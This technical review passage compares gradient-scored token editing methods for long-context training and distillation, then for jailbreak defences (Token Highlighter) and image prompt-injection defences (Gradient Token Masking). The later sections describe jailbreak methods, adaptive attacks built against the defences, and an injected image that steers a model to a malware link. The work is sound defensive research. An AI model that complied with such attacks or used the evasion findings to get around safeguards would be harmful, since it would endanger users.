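They used four groups of tests. The first is LongBench-E, which has 12 datasets of real documents and code. The second is 13 tasks from RULER, a set of synthetic tests such as finding planted facts and tracking variables. The third is five BABILong tasks. The fourth is language modelling on government reports, scored with LongPPL, the perplexity on tokens that depend on distant context. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

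Among the baselines, ordinary training uses the same loss on unedited prompts. LongCE gives key tokens more weight in the loss. LOGO trains the model to prefer good answers over bad ones.

| Training | LongBench-E | RULER, longest prompts | BABILong | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 25.5 | 13.8 | 29.6 | 3.90 |
| LongCE | 34.6 | 71.5 | 33.5 | 3.55 |
| Context Denoising | 39.3 | 73.4 | 33.8 | 3.04 |
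| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| None | 37.1 | 70.6 | 28.9 | 3.22 |
| Ordinary | 37.6 | 70.4 | 29.2 | 3.28 |
| LongCE | 36.9 | 70.8 | 31.6 | 3.24 |
| Context Denoising | 38.9 | 74.1 | 32.4 | 2.10 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct** | | | | |
| None | 48.6 | 76.7 | 40.7 | 4.05 |
| Ordinary | 48.7 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 3.31 |
| LOGO | 49.0 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 4.11 |
| Context Denoising | 50.9 | 78.7 | 43.3 | 2.36 |

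The first LongBench-E figure corrects the average printed in the paper for ordinary training of Llama-3-8B. The printed average is 34.62, identical to the LongCE average in the row below, but the five category scores for ordinary training average 25.5.

Context Denoising Training has the best result in every column, but its margins are less impressive. On LongBench-E, the instruct model gains 2.2 points over ordinary training, and 1.7 of those come from code completion, where the score rises from 57.1 to 65.6. The other four categories gain 0.6 points on average. At the longest RULER setting, which has 50 questions per task, the 1.4-point lead over ordinary training amounts to about nine questions out of 650.

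The code gain may have little to do with distractors. Tang and colleagues attribute it to better attention to local context, and they also mention 263 code examples in the training data. The examples alone don't explain the gain, because ordinary training drew on the same sources and produced none. LongBench-E scores a completion by its similarity to a reference answer, so a needlessly long completion loses points. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B scores 69.3 on code with no further training, 12 points above the instruct version. The instruct model therefore probably loses many points because of the form of its answers, and the new training may have corrected that.

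The paper's best-known claim is that an open 8B model performs comparably to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaging 50.92 on LongBench-E against GPT-4o's 51.00. The averages are close because GPT-4o scores about 15 points higher on questions over several documents but about 16 points lower on summaries.

LongPPL gives clearer evidence that the model uses distant text differently. For the instruct model it falls from 4.05 to 2.36, whereas ordinary training lowers it to 3.31. Perplexity over all tokens rises slightly during the same training, from 5.52 to 5.64, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 4.79 to 5.19. So the models became better at predicting words that depend on distant context and a little worse at predicting text in general.

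Tang and colleagues also tried an ordinary relevance filter, using the retrieval system Contriever to select passages for the instruct model. The LongBench-E average fell from 48.6 to 44.9, mainly because code completion dropped by 15 points. Removing text before the model reads it can hurt performance if the filter drops passages the task needs.

On eight A100 GPUs, the method takes about half an hour longer than ordinary training for every 50 steps, or 2.5 hours longer over 250 steps, after which the scores level off. It improves complex reasoning less than other tasks, and the reason is not yet known.

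### Whether the edit is responsible

Setting $\beta$ to zero would leave the embeddings unchanged. Since the first pass never updates the weights, the procedure would then be ordinary training with some wasted computation. Ordinary training is therefore a good control for the edit, though not a perfect one, because the methods used the same source data in different formats. The paper's significance tests don't isolate the edit's effect, because they compare the trained models with the original ones. The results for other models have the same limitation. Mistral-7B rose from 22.4 to 53.8 on BABILong, but without an ordinarily trained Mistral for comparison, it is unclear how much the edit contributed.

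Even if the edit causes the gain over ordinary training, suppressing noise is only one possible reason. The edit lowers the loss on the correct output before the weights change, so the model trains on inputs that already favor that output. Adversarial training instead adds the gradient to the embeddings, which makes the input harder, but it can also improve a model by making it less sensitive to small changes in the input. Tang and colleagues don't report a run with the sign reversed, which would show whether the direction matters, or a run that edits random tokens. They test the edit's strength by varying the learning rate, which also changes the size of the weight updates.

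The size of the edit is also unclear. The step is so small that the embeddings may barely move, and bfloat16, a number format common in training, rounds away changes of less than about 0.2%. Tang and colleagues don't report how far the embeddings moved. If the distance was tiny, the model trained on almost the same noisy prompts as in ordinary training. That would remove the worry that the model lacks practice with distractors, but it would make a gain of several points hard to explain.

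### Comparing a student's gradients with a teacher's

LeaF is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Guo and colleagues look at problems that the teacher solves and the student gets wrong. In one, five containers of blueberries can be traded for two zucchinis. The teacher's gradients are concentrated on that statement, while the student's are spread over the whole problem. Guo and colleagues infer that the student is responding to text it should ignore, which they call confounding tokens.

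To find them, they compute the size of the loss gradient for each token in both models. The two models' gradients may differ in scale, so they rescale each set to run from 0 to 1:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{g_i - \min_j g_j}{\max_j g_j - \min_j g_j}$$

Here $g_i$ is the size of the gradient. They subtract the student's value from the teacher's, $\Delta_i = \hat g_i^{(T)} - \hat g_i^{(S)}$, and rescale the differences in the same way. A token is a candidate if its rescaled difference is at most a threshold $\tau$, which was between 0.05 and 0.15 in their best runs.

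An invented example is the problem "Tom is 12. He buys 3 bags of 4 apples. How many apples does he buy?" Suppose four of its tokens have these values and no other token is more extreme.

| Token | Teacher | Student | Difference | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3" | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| "4" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| "Tom" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| "12" | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 | 0.00 |

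With a threshold of 0.10, only "12" is a candidate. "Tom" matters to neither model, and the method leaves it alone.

The lowest difference always becomes 0, so the gradients yield at least one candidate for every problem, even one with no distractor. For this reason, a candidate counts as a confounding token only if both models also answer correctly once it is removed.

### Pruning the prompts and training the student

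Guo and colleagues used hard removal, deleting the confounding tokens, and compared two ways of doing it. Collective pruning deletes all of them at once. Span pruning deletes one unbroken run of tokens at a time, so a problem with three such runs yields three shortened copies. On 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, the 3B student scored 50.0% with ordinary distillation, 49.2% with collective pruning and 54.4% with span pruning. The 1B student scored 34.0%, 34.2% and 37.4%, respectively. Guo and colleagues suspect that deleting everything at once leaves broken sentences. Span pruning also produces more training examples per problem, which might account for part of its lead.

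The student then trains on the original prompt $X$ and the pruned prompt $X \setminus A$ together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D\big(p_T(y \mid X) \,\Vert\, p_S(y \mid X)\big) + (1-\lambda)\, D\big(p_T(y \mid X \setminus A) \,\Vert\, p_S(y \mid X \setminus A)\big)$$

The function $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities $p_S$ equal the teacher's $p_T$ and grows as they become more different. The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. If the teacher gives the same answer with and without the distractor, a student trained to match it on both prompts learns to do the same.

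Suppose there are two possible answers and the teacher assigns the correct one 90% probability on both prompts. The student assigns it 60% on the original and 85% on the pruned version. The divergences are 0.226 and 0.011, so nearly all of the loss comes from the original prompt, which ordinary distillation also uses. The second condition makes this imbalance more likely, because it selects deletions after which the student already answers correctly. The student may still learn useful reasoning steps from the pruned copies, since the loss covers the whole response and not only the final answer.

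In a fuller version, Guo and colleagues also prune the response. They split it into two or three segments, treat earlier segments as context for later ones, and delete confounding tokens there. Two segments worked about as well as three, and both did better than pruning the problem alone.

*Pru-CoT* (2026) extends this idea to the written reasoning in the training data. It scores each step using gradients from a frozen student model and aims to remove verbose or redundant ones.

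### The pilot study

Before training any models, Guo and colleagues tested the effect of deletion alone. They took 12,000 mathematics problems and 12,000 programming problems that the teacher had solved, and kept the ones the student got wrong. They then deleted the tokens selected by the gradient comparison and ran the student again. Accuracy rose by over 20% on mathematics and by more than 10% on programming, with larger gains on competition problems than on school-level ones. The student's responses also shared more words with the reference solutions.

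The pilot tested hard removal without changing the weights, so it bears directly on whether the deleted text was doing harm. The evidence is weaker because the student had failed every problem chosen, so its accuracy could not fall. Small models often get a problem right in one wording and wrong in another. If a student would solve a group of failed problems in 20% of harmless rewordings, then deleting any harmless word should fix about 20% of them. The pilot didn't measure this effect by deleting an equal number of random tokens from the same problems. It also left out problems that the student had solved, some of which it might have got wrong after the deletion.

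### Results on mathematics and code

Llama-3.3-70B was the teacher for two Llama 3.2 students, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-72B was the teacher for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The mathematics figures are averages over GSM8K (school word problems), MATH and OlympiadBench, and the code figures are averages over HumanEval+, LeetCode and LiveCodeBench. LeaF here means the version that prunes both the problem and the response.

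| Student | Subject | Before training | Ordinary distillation | LeaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Mathematics | 25.0 | 33.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama 1B | Code | 15.4 | 17.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3B | Mathematics | 44.3 | 50.3 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3B | Code | 27.7 | 31.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Mathematics | 42.9 | 60.4 | 62.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Code | 14.4 | 19.8 | 21.9 |

LeaF beats ordinary distillation by 1.7 to 2.9 points in mathematics and by 2.1 to 2.6 in code. In mathematics, distillation accounts for two thirds to nine tenths of the total gain. Individual differences can be small. The 1B student solves about 67 of the 674 OlympiadBench problems with LeaF and 60 without it. The scores also vary with the training data. With span pruning of the problem alone, the 3B student scores 54.4% on MATH in the pruning comparison, which used 86,000 examples, and 51.8% in the main results. That 2.6-point gap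 is about as large as LeaF's advantage in the table. Still, LeaF is ahead in all six rows, which would be unlikely if pruning did nothing.

There is much less evidence on question answering. The conference abstract of *Learning to Focus* claims gains on multi-hop questions, which require several facts, but gives no scores. The June 2025 version covers only mathematics and code, and lists long texts as a limitation. Documents with irrelevant passages would test resistance to distractors more directly than short mathematics problems, where most words have some purpose.

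Guo and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which tokens to delete. Deleting the same number of tokens at random gave worse results than ordinary distillation on GSM8K and OlympiadBench and slightly better results on MATH. Deleting the tokens with the highest perplexity, those the model found hardest to predict, helped modestly on GSM8K and MATH but did no better than random deletion on OlympiadBench. Choosing tokens by comparing gradients worked best on all three benchmarks.

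Adding shortened copies of the training problems is therefore not enough to produce the gain. The choice of tokens to delete matters, though the random control may be too easy to beat. Random deletion leaves gaps scattered across a problem, while span pruning removes one connected piece. Guo and colleagues mention filtering the training data in the same way for the perplexity method, but not for random deletion. If they didn't check that both models answer the random copies correctly, some of those copies probably lacked information that the solution needs. The comparison with the perplexity method is fairer, and the gradient method's clearest lead in that comparison is on the hardest benchmark.

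Guo and colleagues conclude that difficult problems require an advanced teacher to guide the selection. But the perplexity method they compare with theirs uses neither gradients nor a teacher, so a version that used only the student's gradients would be needed to show which of the two matters. In their conference slides, they list the need for a strong teacher and the fixed threshold as limitations. The best threshold was higher for the 1B student than for the 3B one, so a new student needs its own threshold search.

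### Opposite choices of tokens

The two methods can treat the same token in opposite ways, even with the same gradients. In the problem about apples, the student's four values are 0.7, 0.4, 0.0 and 1.0, with an average of 0.525. If these were the only tokens, Context Denoising Training would treat "4" and "Tom" as noise and edit them. It would keep "12" unedited as a critical token, because the student responds to it most. LeaF would delete "12" and keep the other three.

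| | Context Denoising Training | LeaF |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement of relevance | The model's own gradients, given the correct output | Teacher's gradients against the student's, then a check of both models' answers |
| Tokens it changes | Those with below-average gradients | Those to which the student responds much more than the teacher |
| Change | Gradient subtraction | Hard removal |
| Training input | Edited prompts | Original and pruned prompts |
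| Control for the training itself | Ordinary training | Ordinary distillation |
| Control for the choice of tokens | None | Random and high-perplexity tokens |

A single model's gradient norm, like the IG score, can be as high for a misleading distractor as for a fact the model needs. LeaF instead compares the student's gradients with the teacher's, so it can detect when the student responds too strongly to a token. This works only where the teacher is better than the student. If a distractor misleads both models equally, the difference is near zero and the distractor stays in the prompt.

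Hard removal also makes LeaF's results easier to interpret. Subtracting the gradient of the loss from a token's embedding can add information about the answer to it, and deleting the token avoids this. The choice of deletions still conveys some information about the answer, because Guo and colleagues keep only those that lead to a correct one. But a reader can inspect the shortened problem and judge whether the missing words were irrelevant, which is impossible with an embedding that has moved by a fraction of a percent.

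## Shrinking the embeddings of the most influential tokens

Token Highlighter defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with harmful requests. It computes its gradient scores from a fixed target sentence, so it doesn't need a correct answer. It targets unwanted influence rather than irrelevant text, but it shows what gradient-scored edits to embeddings can do while a model is in use.

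Hu and colleagues built on the observation that a jailbroken model often starts its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here's". Their method finds the tokens that most affect how likely the model is to start that way and shrinks their embeddings before the model answers.

### The steps of Token Highlighter

Let $y$ be the fixed sentence, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", and let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the embeddings of the user's query. The affirmation loss is

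$$L = -\log P(y \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

For each query, the method does the following:

1. Compute the affirmation loss and work backwards to its gradient $g_i$ with respect to each embedding $x_i$.
2. Score each token by its gradient norm, $\lVert g_i \rVert$.
3. Select the fraction $\alpha$ of tokens with the highest scores.
4. Apply soft removal to those tokens, multiplying their embeddings by $\beta$, and generate the reply from the edited query.

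Unlike Context Denoising Training, which edits the tokens with low scores, Token Highlighter edits those with high scores. It uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to shrink, so the edit, like deletion, doesn't add the target answer to the embeddings.

The method selects the same fraction of tokens in every query, including harmless ones. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the setting in the main experiments, it shrinks the embeddings of a quarter of the tokens in "How do I make apple juice?" Hu and colleagues found that in harmless questions it mostly selects words and punctuation that mark a question or request, such as "How", "Please" and "?". In their examples of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, every selected token was in the appended string.

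### Five tokens by hand

In this invented example, the query is "Please describe a dangerous prank" and each embedding has two numbers. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the method selects $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ tokens. In the table, $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the affirmative sentence. The last column, $-0.5\, g \cdot x$, is a first-order estimate of how much halving the token's embedding changes that log-probability.

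| Token | Embedding $x$ | Gradient $g$ | Gradient norm | Effect of halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please" | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | −1.00 |
| "describe" | (1, 2) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | −0.55 |
| "a" | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| "dangerous" | (2, 2) | (−0.8, 0) | 0.8 | +0.80 |
| "prank" | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) | 0.4 | −0.20 |

"Please" and "dangerous" have the largest norms, so their embeddings become (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Halving "Please" makes the affirmative sentence less likely, as intended. But "dangerous" was also making that sentence less likely, so halving it undoes most of the reduction. Together, the changes lower the log-probability by 0.2, which multiplies the probability by $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$. Selecting tokens by the signed product $g \cdot x$ would have picked "Please" and "describe" instead and multiplied the probability by $e^{-1.55} = 0.21$.

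The norm would choose the same tokens even if the target were a refusal, at least in a simple case. Suppose that the model either agrees, with probability $p$, or refuses, and let $z$ be the difference between the two logits. Then

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla z, \qquad \nabla \log (1-p) = -p\,\nabla z$$

The two gradients differ only by a factor that is the same for every token, so their norms rank the tokens identically. In a real model, which has many possible replies, the two rankings would match less closely. Still, the score is better described as finding tokens that influence the choice between agreeing and refusing than as finding tokens that cause agreement.

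### Results on two models from 2023

Hu and colleagues tested LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, from Meta, and Vicuna-7B-V1.5, a version of Llama 2 further trained on 70,000 conversations between users and assistants. They applied six attacks to 100 harmful instructions, for a total of 600 prompts per model. Besides GCG, they used AIM, which puts the request into a fixed template; Manyshot, which puts invented dialogues before it; and AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, which rewrite it automatically.

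The attack success rate is the percentage of prompts for which the classifier Llama Guard 2 labeled the reply unsafe. To check for damage to ordinary answers, they used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the tested model won. They set $\beta$ to 0.3 for Vicuna and 0.5 for LLaMA-2.

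| Defence | Vicuna, attack success | Vicuna, win rate | LLaMA-2, attack success | LLaMA-2, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 77.2 | 11.5 | 76.3 |
| Token Highlighter | 14.2 | 69.8 | 1.8 | 74.7 |
| Random soft removal | 55.0 | 74.3 | 3.0 | 77.5 |
| Gradient Cuff | 40.8 | 73.8 | 1.7 | 74.1 |
| Semantic Smoothing | 13.2 | 30.1 | 0.3 | 32.5 |
| Self Reminder | 42.7 | 68.4 | 0.2 | 50.1 |

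Random soft removal shrinks the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. Gradient Cuff, an earlier method by the same team, rejects suspicious queries. Semantic Smoothing combines the replies to many summarised copies of the query, and Self Reminder adds text telling the model to be responsible. The paper's main text gives Gradient Cuff's success rate on Vicuna as 24.3%, but the six results in the appendix average 40.8%. Token Highlighter performs better than Gradient Cuff whichever figure is used.

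On Vicuna, the defence nearly eliminates some attacks but leaves others fairly effective. AutoDAN's success rate falls from 89% to 1%, AIM's from 85% to 5% and Manyshot's from 66% to zero. But PAIR's falls only from 48% to 27%, and TAP's from 63% to 38%. Both PAIR and TAP use a second language model to keep rewriting the request until it works. Perhaps this spreads the influence over too much of the prompt for editing a quarter of the tokens to remove it.

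The LLaMA-2 results give little evidence about whether the choice of tokens matters, because only 69 of the 600 prompts succeeded without a defence, and 50 of those came from GCG. Token Highlighter left 11 successes and random shrinking left 18. LLaMA-2 is also unusually resistant to attacks. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compared eight models on a different set of attacks and found LLaMA-2 the safest, with 86.5% of its replies safe, versus 21.7% for the weakest model.

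The comparison with random tokens on Vicuna is much more informative, but it overstates the value of the selection. Shrinking influential tokens is a stronger intervention than shrinking random ones, and it lowers answer quality on ordinary questions more. A fairer comparison holds the win rate about equal. With $\beta = 0.4$, Token Highlighter has a win rate of 75.1% and an attack success rate of 46.3%, against 74.3% and 55.0% for random shrinking. At that win rate, selecting tokens by gradient score lowers the attack success rate by about 9 percentage points, rather than the 41 in the table. The gap could be larger at lower win rates, but checking this would require running random shrinking with a smaller $\beta$.

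A lower success rate also doesn't prove that the model has gone back to refusing. If shrinking garbles the request and the model replies with harmless nonsense, the classifier will probably count the reply as safe.

### How much to shrink, and how many tokens

Hu and colleagues varied both settings on Vicuna. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the win rate.

| Fraction of tokens $\alpha$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
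|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14.2 / 69.8 | 46.3 / 75.1 | 59.7 / 77.2 |
| 0.50 | 8.0 / 58.8 | 33.5 / 73.3 | 54.5 / 75.7 |
| 0.75 | 9.7 / 46.4 | 21.0 / 69.1 | 50.7 / 75.6 |

Stronger shrinking improves protection but makes the answers worse. Selecting more tokens mostly does the same, except that going from half to three quarters at $\beta = 0.3$ lowers the win rate by 12 points without improving protection. The default setting, in the top left, is a good choice among the nine. Hu and colleagues chose $\beta$ to balance the two measures and don't mention using a separate set of prompts to do so, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

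The effect of $\beta$ is very uneven. With a quarter of the tokens selected, AIM succeeds 88% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$, 85% at 0.4 and 5% at 0.3. The first-order estimate of the change in log-probability is proportional to $1 - \beta$, so it grows by only 40% between 0.5 and 0.3, but a smooth change can flip a reply from compliance to refusal once it passes some threshold. By contrast, halving three quarters of the query's embeddings lowers the win rate by less than two points, perhaps because normalisation undoes much of the shrinking. Anyone using the method on a new model would have to search for a suitable $\beta$ again.

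### Soft removal against deletion

Hu and colleagues introduced soft removal as a gentler alternative to deleting tokens, which earlier work had found to harm answers to ordinary questions. But they never tested deleting the tokens their scores selected, so their experiments don't show that shrinking embeddings works better than deleting tokens.

Hu and colleagues' nearest baseline, Erase Check, uses the model to check whether the query or any shortened version of it is harmful. Its win rate on Vicuna is only 21.1%, which they attribute to the many harmless queries it rejects. This is a different problem from answering a query with missing words.

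The smallest $\beta$ they tested was 0.2, in combination with Self Reminder. The win rate fell from 53.6% at $\beta = 0.3$ to 32.8% at 0.2, while attack success fell only from 2.3% to 1.5%. Shrinking to zero would presumably lower the win rate further. Deleting the tokens might do less damage than leaving nearly blank embeddings, because the remaining embeddings are ordinary ones that the model was trained on. LeaF's results with hard removal make the two methods worth comparing.

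### Attackers who know about the defence

A fixed defence may work only until attackers adapt to it, so Hu and colleagues built versions of GCG and TAP that search for prompts against the protected model. Adapting the attacks raised their success rates on Vicuna by about 10 points for GCG and 4 for TAP, and on LLaMA-2 by 2 points and 1 point.

These increases are small, and the paper deserves credit for testing adaptive attacks at all. But the defence's designers ran the tests themselves, using two search methods. In a stronger test, other people would try to break the defence, including with attacks that target its assumption that a harmful reply starts with agreement.

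### Newer models and the cost of the gradients

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, applied Token Highlighter to four models from 2023 and 2024, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.5$. They used only prompts that had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defence was 100%. With Token Highlighter, it was 76% on Mistral-7B, 64% on Qwen2.5-7B, 28% on Llama-3.1-8B and 25% on Gemma-2-9B. The average win rate hardly changed, at 82.9% against 83.2%. Because model outputs are partly random, some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second try without any defence. However, the team chose $\beta$ to match the success rate of their own proposed defence, so stronger shrinking might have blocked more prompts.

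The same work measured the models' attention to the harmful request as a ratio of their attention to it when it appeared alone. On Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 to 0.3 as GCG optimised its added string. As $\beta$ decreased, the ratio rose again and the attacks succeeded less often. Both trends also appeared with SmoothLLM, which alters characters at random, so the rise in attention isn't specific to gradient-based selection.

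*SelfGrader* (2026), a paper from a different team that proposes a competing defence, reports a less favourable comparison. In its tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from 2024, Token Highlighter reduced average attack success from 10.0% to 3.3%, while Gradient Cuff reduced it to 2.4%. More than half of Token Highlighter's reduction came from one attack, ActorAttack, whose success rate fell from 22.7% to zero. Across the other five attacks, the average fell from 7.4% to 4.0%.

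The two teams also disagree about the method's overhead. Hu and colleagues describe it as small, because the method adds one forward and one backward pass to generating a reply. *SelfGrader* lists a latency of 27.8 seconds, against 0.86 for the undefended model, and 29 GB of extra memory. One additional pass over a short prompt shouldn't take 27 seconds. GradSafe, another gradient-based defence, took 3.2 seconds in the same comparison, so the implementation may account for much of the delay. The extra memory is easier to explain. The estimate in *Attention Slipping* includes a gradient for every weight of the model, which takes as much space as the weights. The method needs only the gradients of the embeddings, and freezing the weights would avoid storing the rest.

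### What a fixed target sentence assumes

The fixed sentence gives Token Highlighter a target before there is any response to the query, and its exact wording matters little. On Vicuna, the attack success rate was 14.2% with the default sentence, and 14.3% and 14.5% with two other openings, one of which was just "Here is".

A fixed target works here because successful jailbreaks make the model agree at the start of its reply, so one sentence can serve as the target for thousands of different jailbreaks. The method also relies on the model still being able to answer harmless requests after the edit, since "Sure" is the right way to start most replies.

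Ordinary distractors have no such shared effect on the output. "Japan is in Asia." makes "Asia" more likely, while a misleading statement about Mary's apple might make "bathroom" more likely. A fixed target could work in a narrower setting where the wrong output is always the same, for example if irrelevant remarks in customer reviews kept pushing a classifier towards "negative". But the method would also find the tokens that should affect that label.

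For open questions, the target would have to change with the prompt. One option is to run the question with and without the surrounding text, find the answer whose probability rises most when the text is present, and use that answer's log-probability as the target. In the Greece example, this would probably select "Asia" and so identify the distractor. But in the story about Mary, the text supplies the correct answer, "office", so the same procedure would suppress the sentences the model needs. The procedure can't distinguish these cases without an independent way to tell whether the text helped.

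A defence against jailbreaks can also succeed by disrupting the prompt, because a refusal or a useless reply counts as safe. When the goal is to suppress a distractor, the model still has to answer the question correctly from the rest of the prompt.

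## Gradient-guided suppression in models that read images

Images can contain distractors too. An attacker can change a photograph's pixels so slightly that people don't notice, yet make a model output the attacker's message instead of answering the user's question. A defence has to remove this influence and leave the rest of the image usable so that the model can still answer.

### From image patches to embeddings

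A vision-language model divides an image into small square patches. A vision encoder, usually a transformer itself, turns the patches into vectors, and a small network converts each vector to the length of a token embedding. The language model receives the converted vectors, called image tokens, in one sequence with the text tokens. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses 576 image tokens per image. Computing a gradient norm requires only an embedding and an output, and soft removal requires only an embedding, so both work on image tokens without changes.

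No word in the vocabulary corresponds to an image token. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) looked up the words whose embeddings were closest to image tokens and found unrelated strings such as "_status". The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was only about 0.1 for most patches. But image tokens already carry meaning when they enter the first layer. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that their nearest neighbours among other image tokens at that point come from visually related regions.

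Even after hard removal, nobody can read the edited part of the prompt as text. An inspector can mark the suppressed patches on the picture, but only approximately, because the vision encoder's attention has already mixed information between patches. Suppressing one image token may leave traces of its patch in other tokens.

### Finding the tokens behind an injected instruction

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, developed Gradient Token Masking (GTM) to defend against images that attackers have optimised to make a model give a chosen reply. In one of their examples, a user asks for three multiplication exercises, and the image causes the model to tell the user to download a guide from a malware site. GTM isn't designed for instructions that a person could read in the image, such as text on a sign.

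They first tested whether such an attack depends on the whole image. They moved a short window along the sequence of image tokens, replaced the embeddings inside it with zero vectors, and measured how often the attack still worked at each position. Zeroing most positions made little difference, but zeroing a few narrow regions made the attack fail. This is good evidence, obtained without gradients, that these attacks depended on a small group of tokens.

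A defence needs to find that group without trying every window. Zhang and colleagues reject the natural score, the gradient norm for the loss on the attacker's full reply, as too slow. The defender doesn't know this reply in advance, so they would have to let the model generate it, as it does when the attack succeeds, and then work backwards from it.

Taking the gradient from only the first token of the reply requires much less computation, but it fails when the attacker's reply starts with the same word as an ordinary reply, such as "I". The model would have chosen that word anyway, so the gradient mostly reflects the ordinary prediction. If the model is nearly certain of the word, the gradient is close to zero for every image token.

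GTM instead uses the vector $h_1$ that the last layer produces at the position where the model predicts the first token of its reply. The score of an image token with embedding $e_j$ is

$$s_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j} \lVert h_1 \rVert \big\rVert$$

This measures how strongly a small change in the embedding can change the length of $h_1$. It requires no target reply, known or guessed.

### What the proof assumes

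Zhang and colleagues prove that this score ranks image tokens in nearly the same order as the gradient norm for the attacker's full reply. Let $J_j$ be the matrix of derivatives of $h_1$ with respect to $e_j$, and let $L$ be the loss on the full reply. The proof compares two gradients:

$$\nabla_{e_j}\lVert h_1\rVert = \frac{J_j^\top h_1}{\lVert h_1\rVert}, \qquad \nabla_{e_j} L \approx J_j^\top g + b_j$$

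Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the later tokens with respect to $h_1$, and $b_j$ is a background term unrelated to the attack. If $g$ is a positive multiple of $h_1$ and $b_j$ hardly varies between tokens, the two gradients rank the tokens similarly.

The proof assumes that the attack changes the embeddings only slightly, that the model's functions are smooth, and that the attack succeeds, which are ordinary assumptions for a first-order argument. It also assumes that the model is nearly certain of the first token and that the attacker's reply starts with it. But the conclusion depends mostly on the claim that $g$ points along $h_1$, which the proof also assumes.

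A small example shows what happens without it. Let $h_1 = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and let each embedding be a single number. Slightly raising token A's embedding moves $h_1$ in the direction $(1, 0)$, and raising token B's moves it in the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| GTM score | 0.6 | 0 |
| Size of the loss gradient if $g = (3, 4)$ | 3 | 0 |
| Size of the loss gradient if $g = (1, -1)$ | 1 | 1.4 |

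Token B rotates $h_1$ without changing its length, so its score is zero. That score is correct if $g$ is parallel to $h_1$. With the other $g$, token B matters more than token A, but its score is still zero.

The proof also assumes that the later tokens depend on the image mainly through $h_1$. But in a standard transformer, $h_1$ only produces the logits for the first token, and later positions read keys and values that the model computes before $h_1$. Once the first token is fixed, changing $h_1$ has no effect on the rest of the reply. So $h_1$ can at best be correlated with the attack's effect on later tokens.

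The experiments support GTM's score better than the proof does. In a test where the attacker's reply and the ordinary one began with the same token, attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time with first-token scores and 24.6% with GTM's. These percentages appear to be out of 110 prompts, so the difference is about seven prompts. A larger test used two published jailbreaks that steer the start of the reply. GTM's score helped there too, but the simpler first-token score already provided most of the protection. UltraBreak's success rate was 71.5% without a defence, 13.1% with first-token scores and 7.9% with GTM's. For JPS, the figures were 97.7%, 31.5% and 20.2%.

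### Masking 5% of every image

GTM runs the model once, backpropagates to get the scores, and replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5% of image tokens with zero vectors. The model then generates its reply from the edited sequence. This is soft removal with a factor of zero, so the tokens keep their positions. In LLaVA-1.5, it would zero out 29 of the 576 image tokens. Like Token Highlighter, GTM edits a fixed share of tokens, chosen by highest score, in every input, whether or not there is an attack.

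The table gives attack success rates in percent. VMA and ImgHijack inject general instructions, while the other attacks are jailbreaks.

| Attack | No defence | GTM |
|---|---|---|
| VMA on Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 | 0.0 |
| VMA on Phi-3-Vision | 99.1 | 1.6 |
| VMA on LLaVA-1.5 | 99.6 | 1.3 |
| ImgHijack, fixed message, small changes to all pixels | 100.0 | 0.9 |
| ImgHijack, fixed message, 320-pixel moving patch | 48.2 | 13.6 |
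| BAP, altered image and text | 30.9 | 20.9 |
| UMK, altered image and text | 98.2 | 24.6 |

GTM nearly eliminates most image-only attacks, including some that can change pixels without limit, even though its proof assumes small changes. It is less effective when the attacker also alters the text, perhaps because it edits only image tokens. CIDER, an existing defence, stopped UMK completely but had no effect on BAP.

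These rates measure only how often the attacker's reply appeared. Zhang and colleagues give examples of sensible answers to attacked images but don't report how often the answers were correct, so it is hard to say how well the method restores the information the user asked about.

They also tested attackers who knew about the defence. The most effective strategy applied GTM at every step of the attack's optimisation, so that the attack had to work without its highest-scoring tokens. When each pixel could change by up to 32 of 256 levels, the success rate rose from 0.9% to 19.1%. With changes of up to 64 levels, it rose from zero to 31.8%, nearly half of the 68.2% without a defence. Attacks may therefore concentrate on a few tokens mainly because they have not had to spread out. These attacks were limited to 1,000 optimisation steps, and more steps might help them further.

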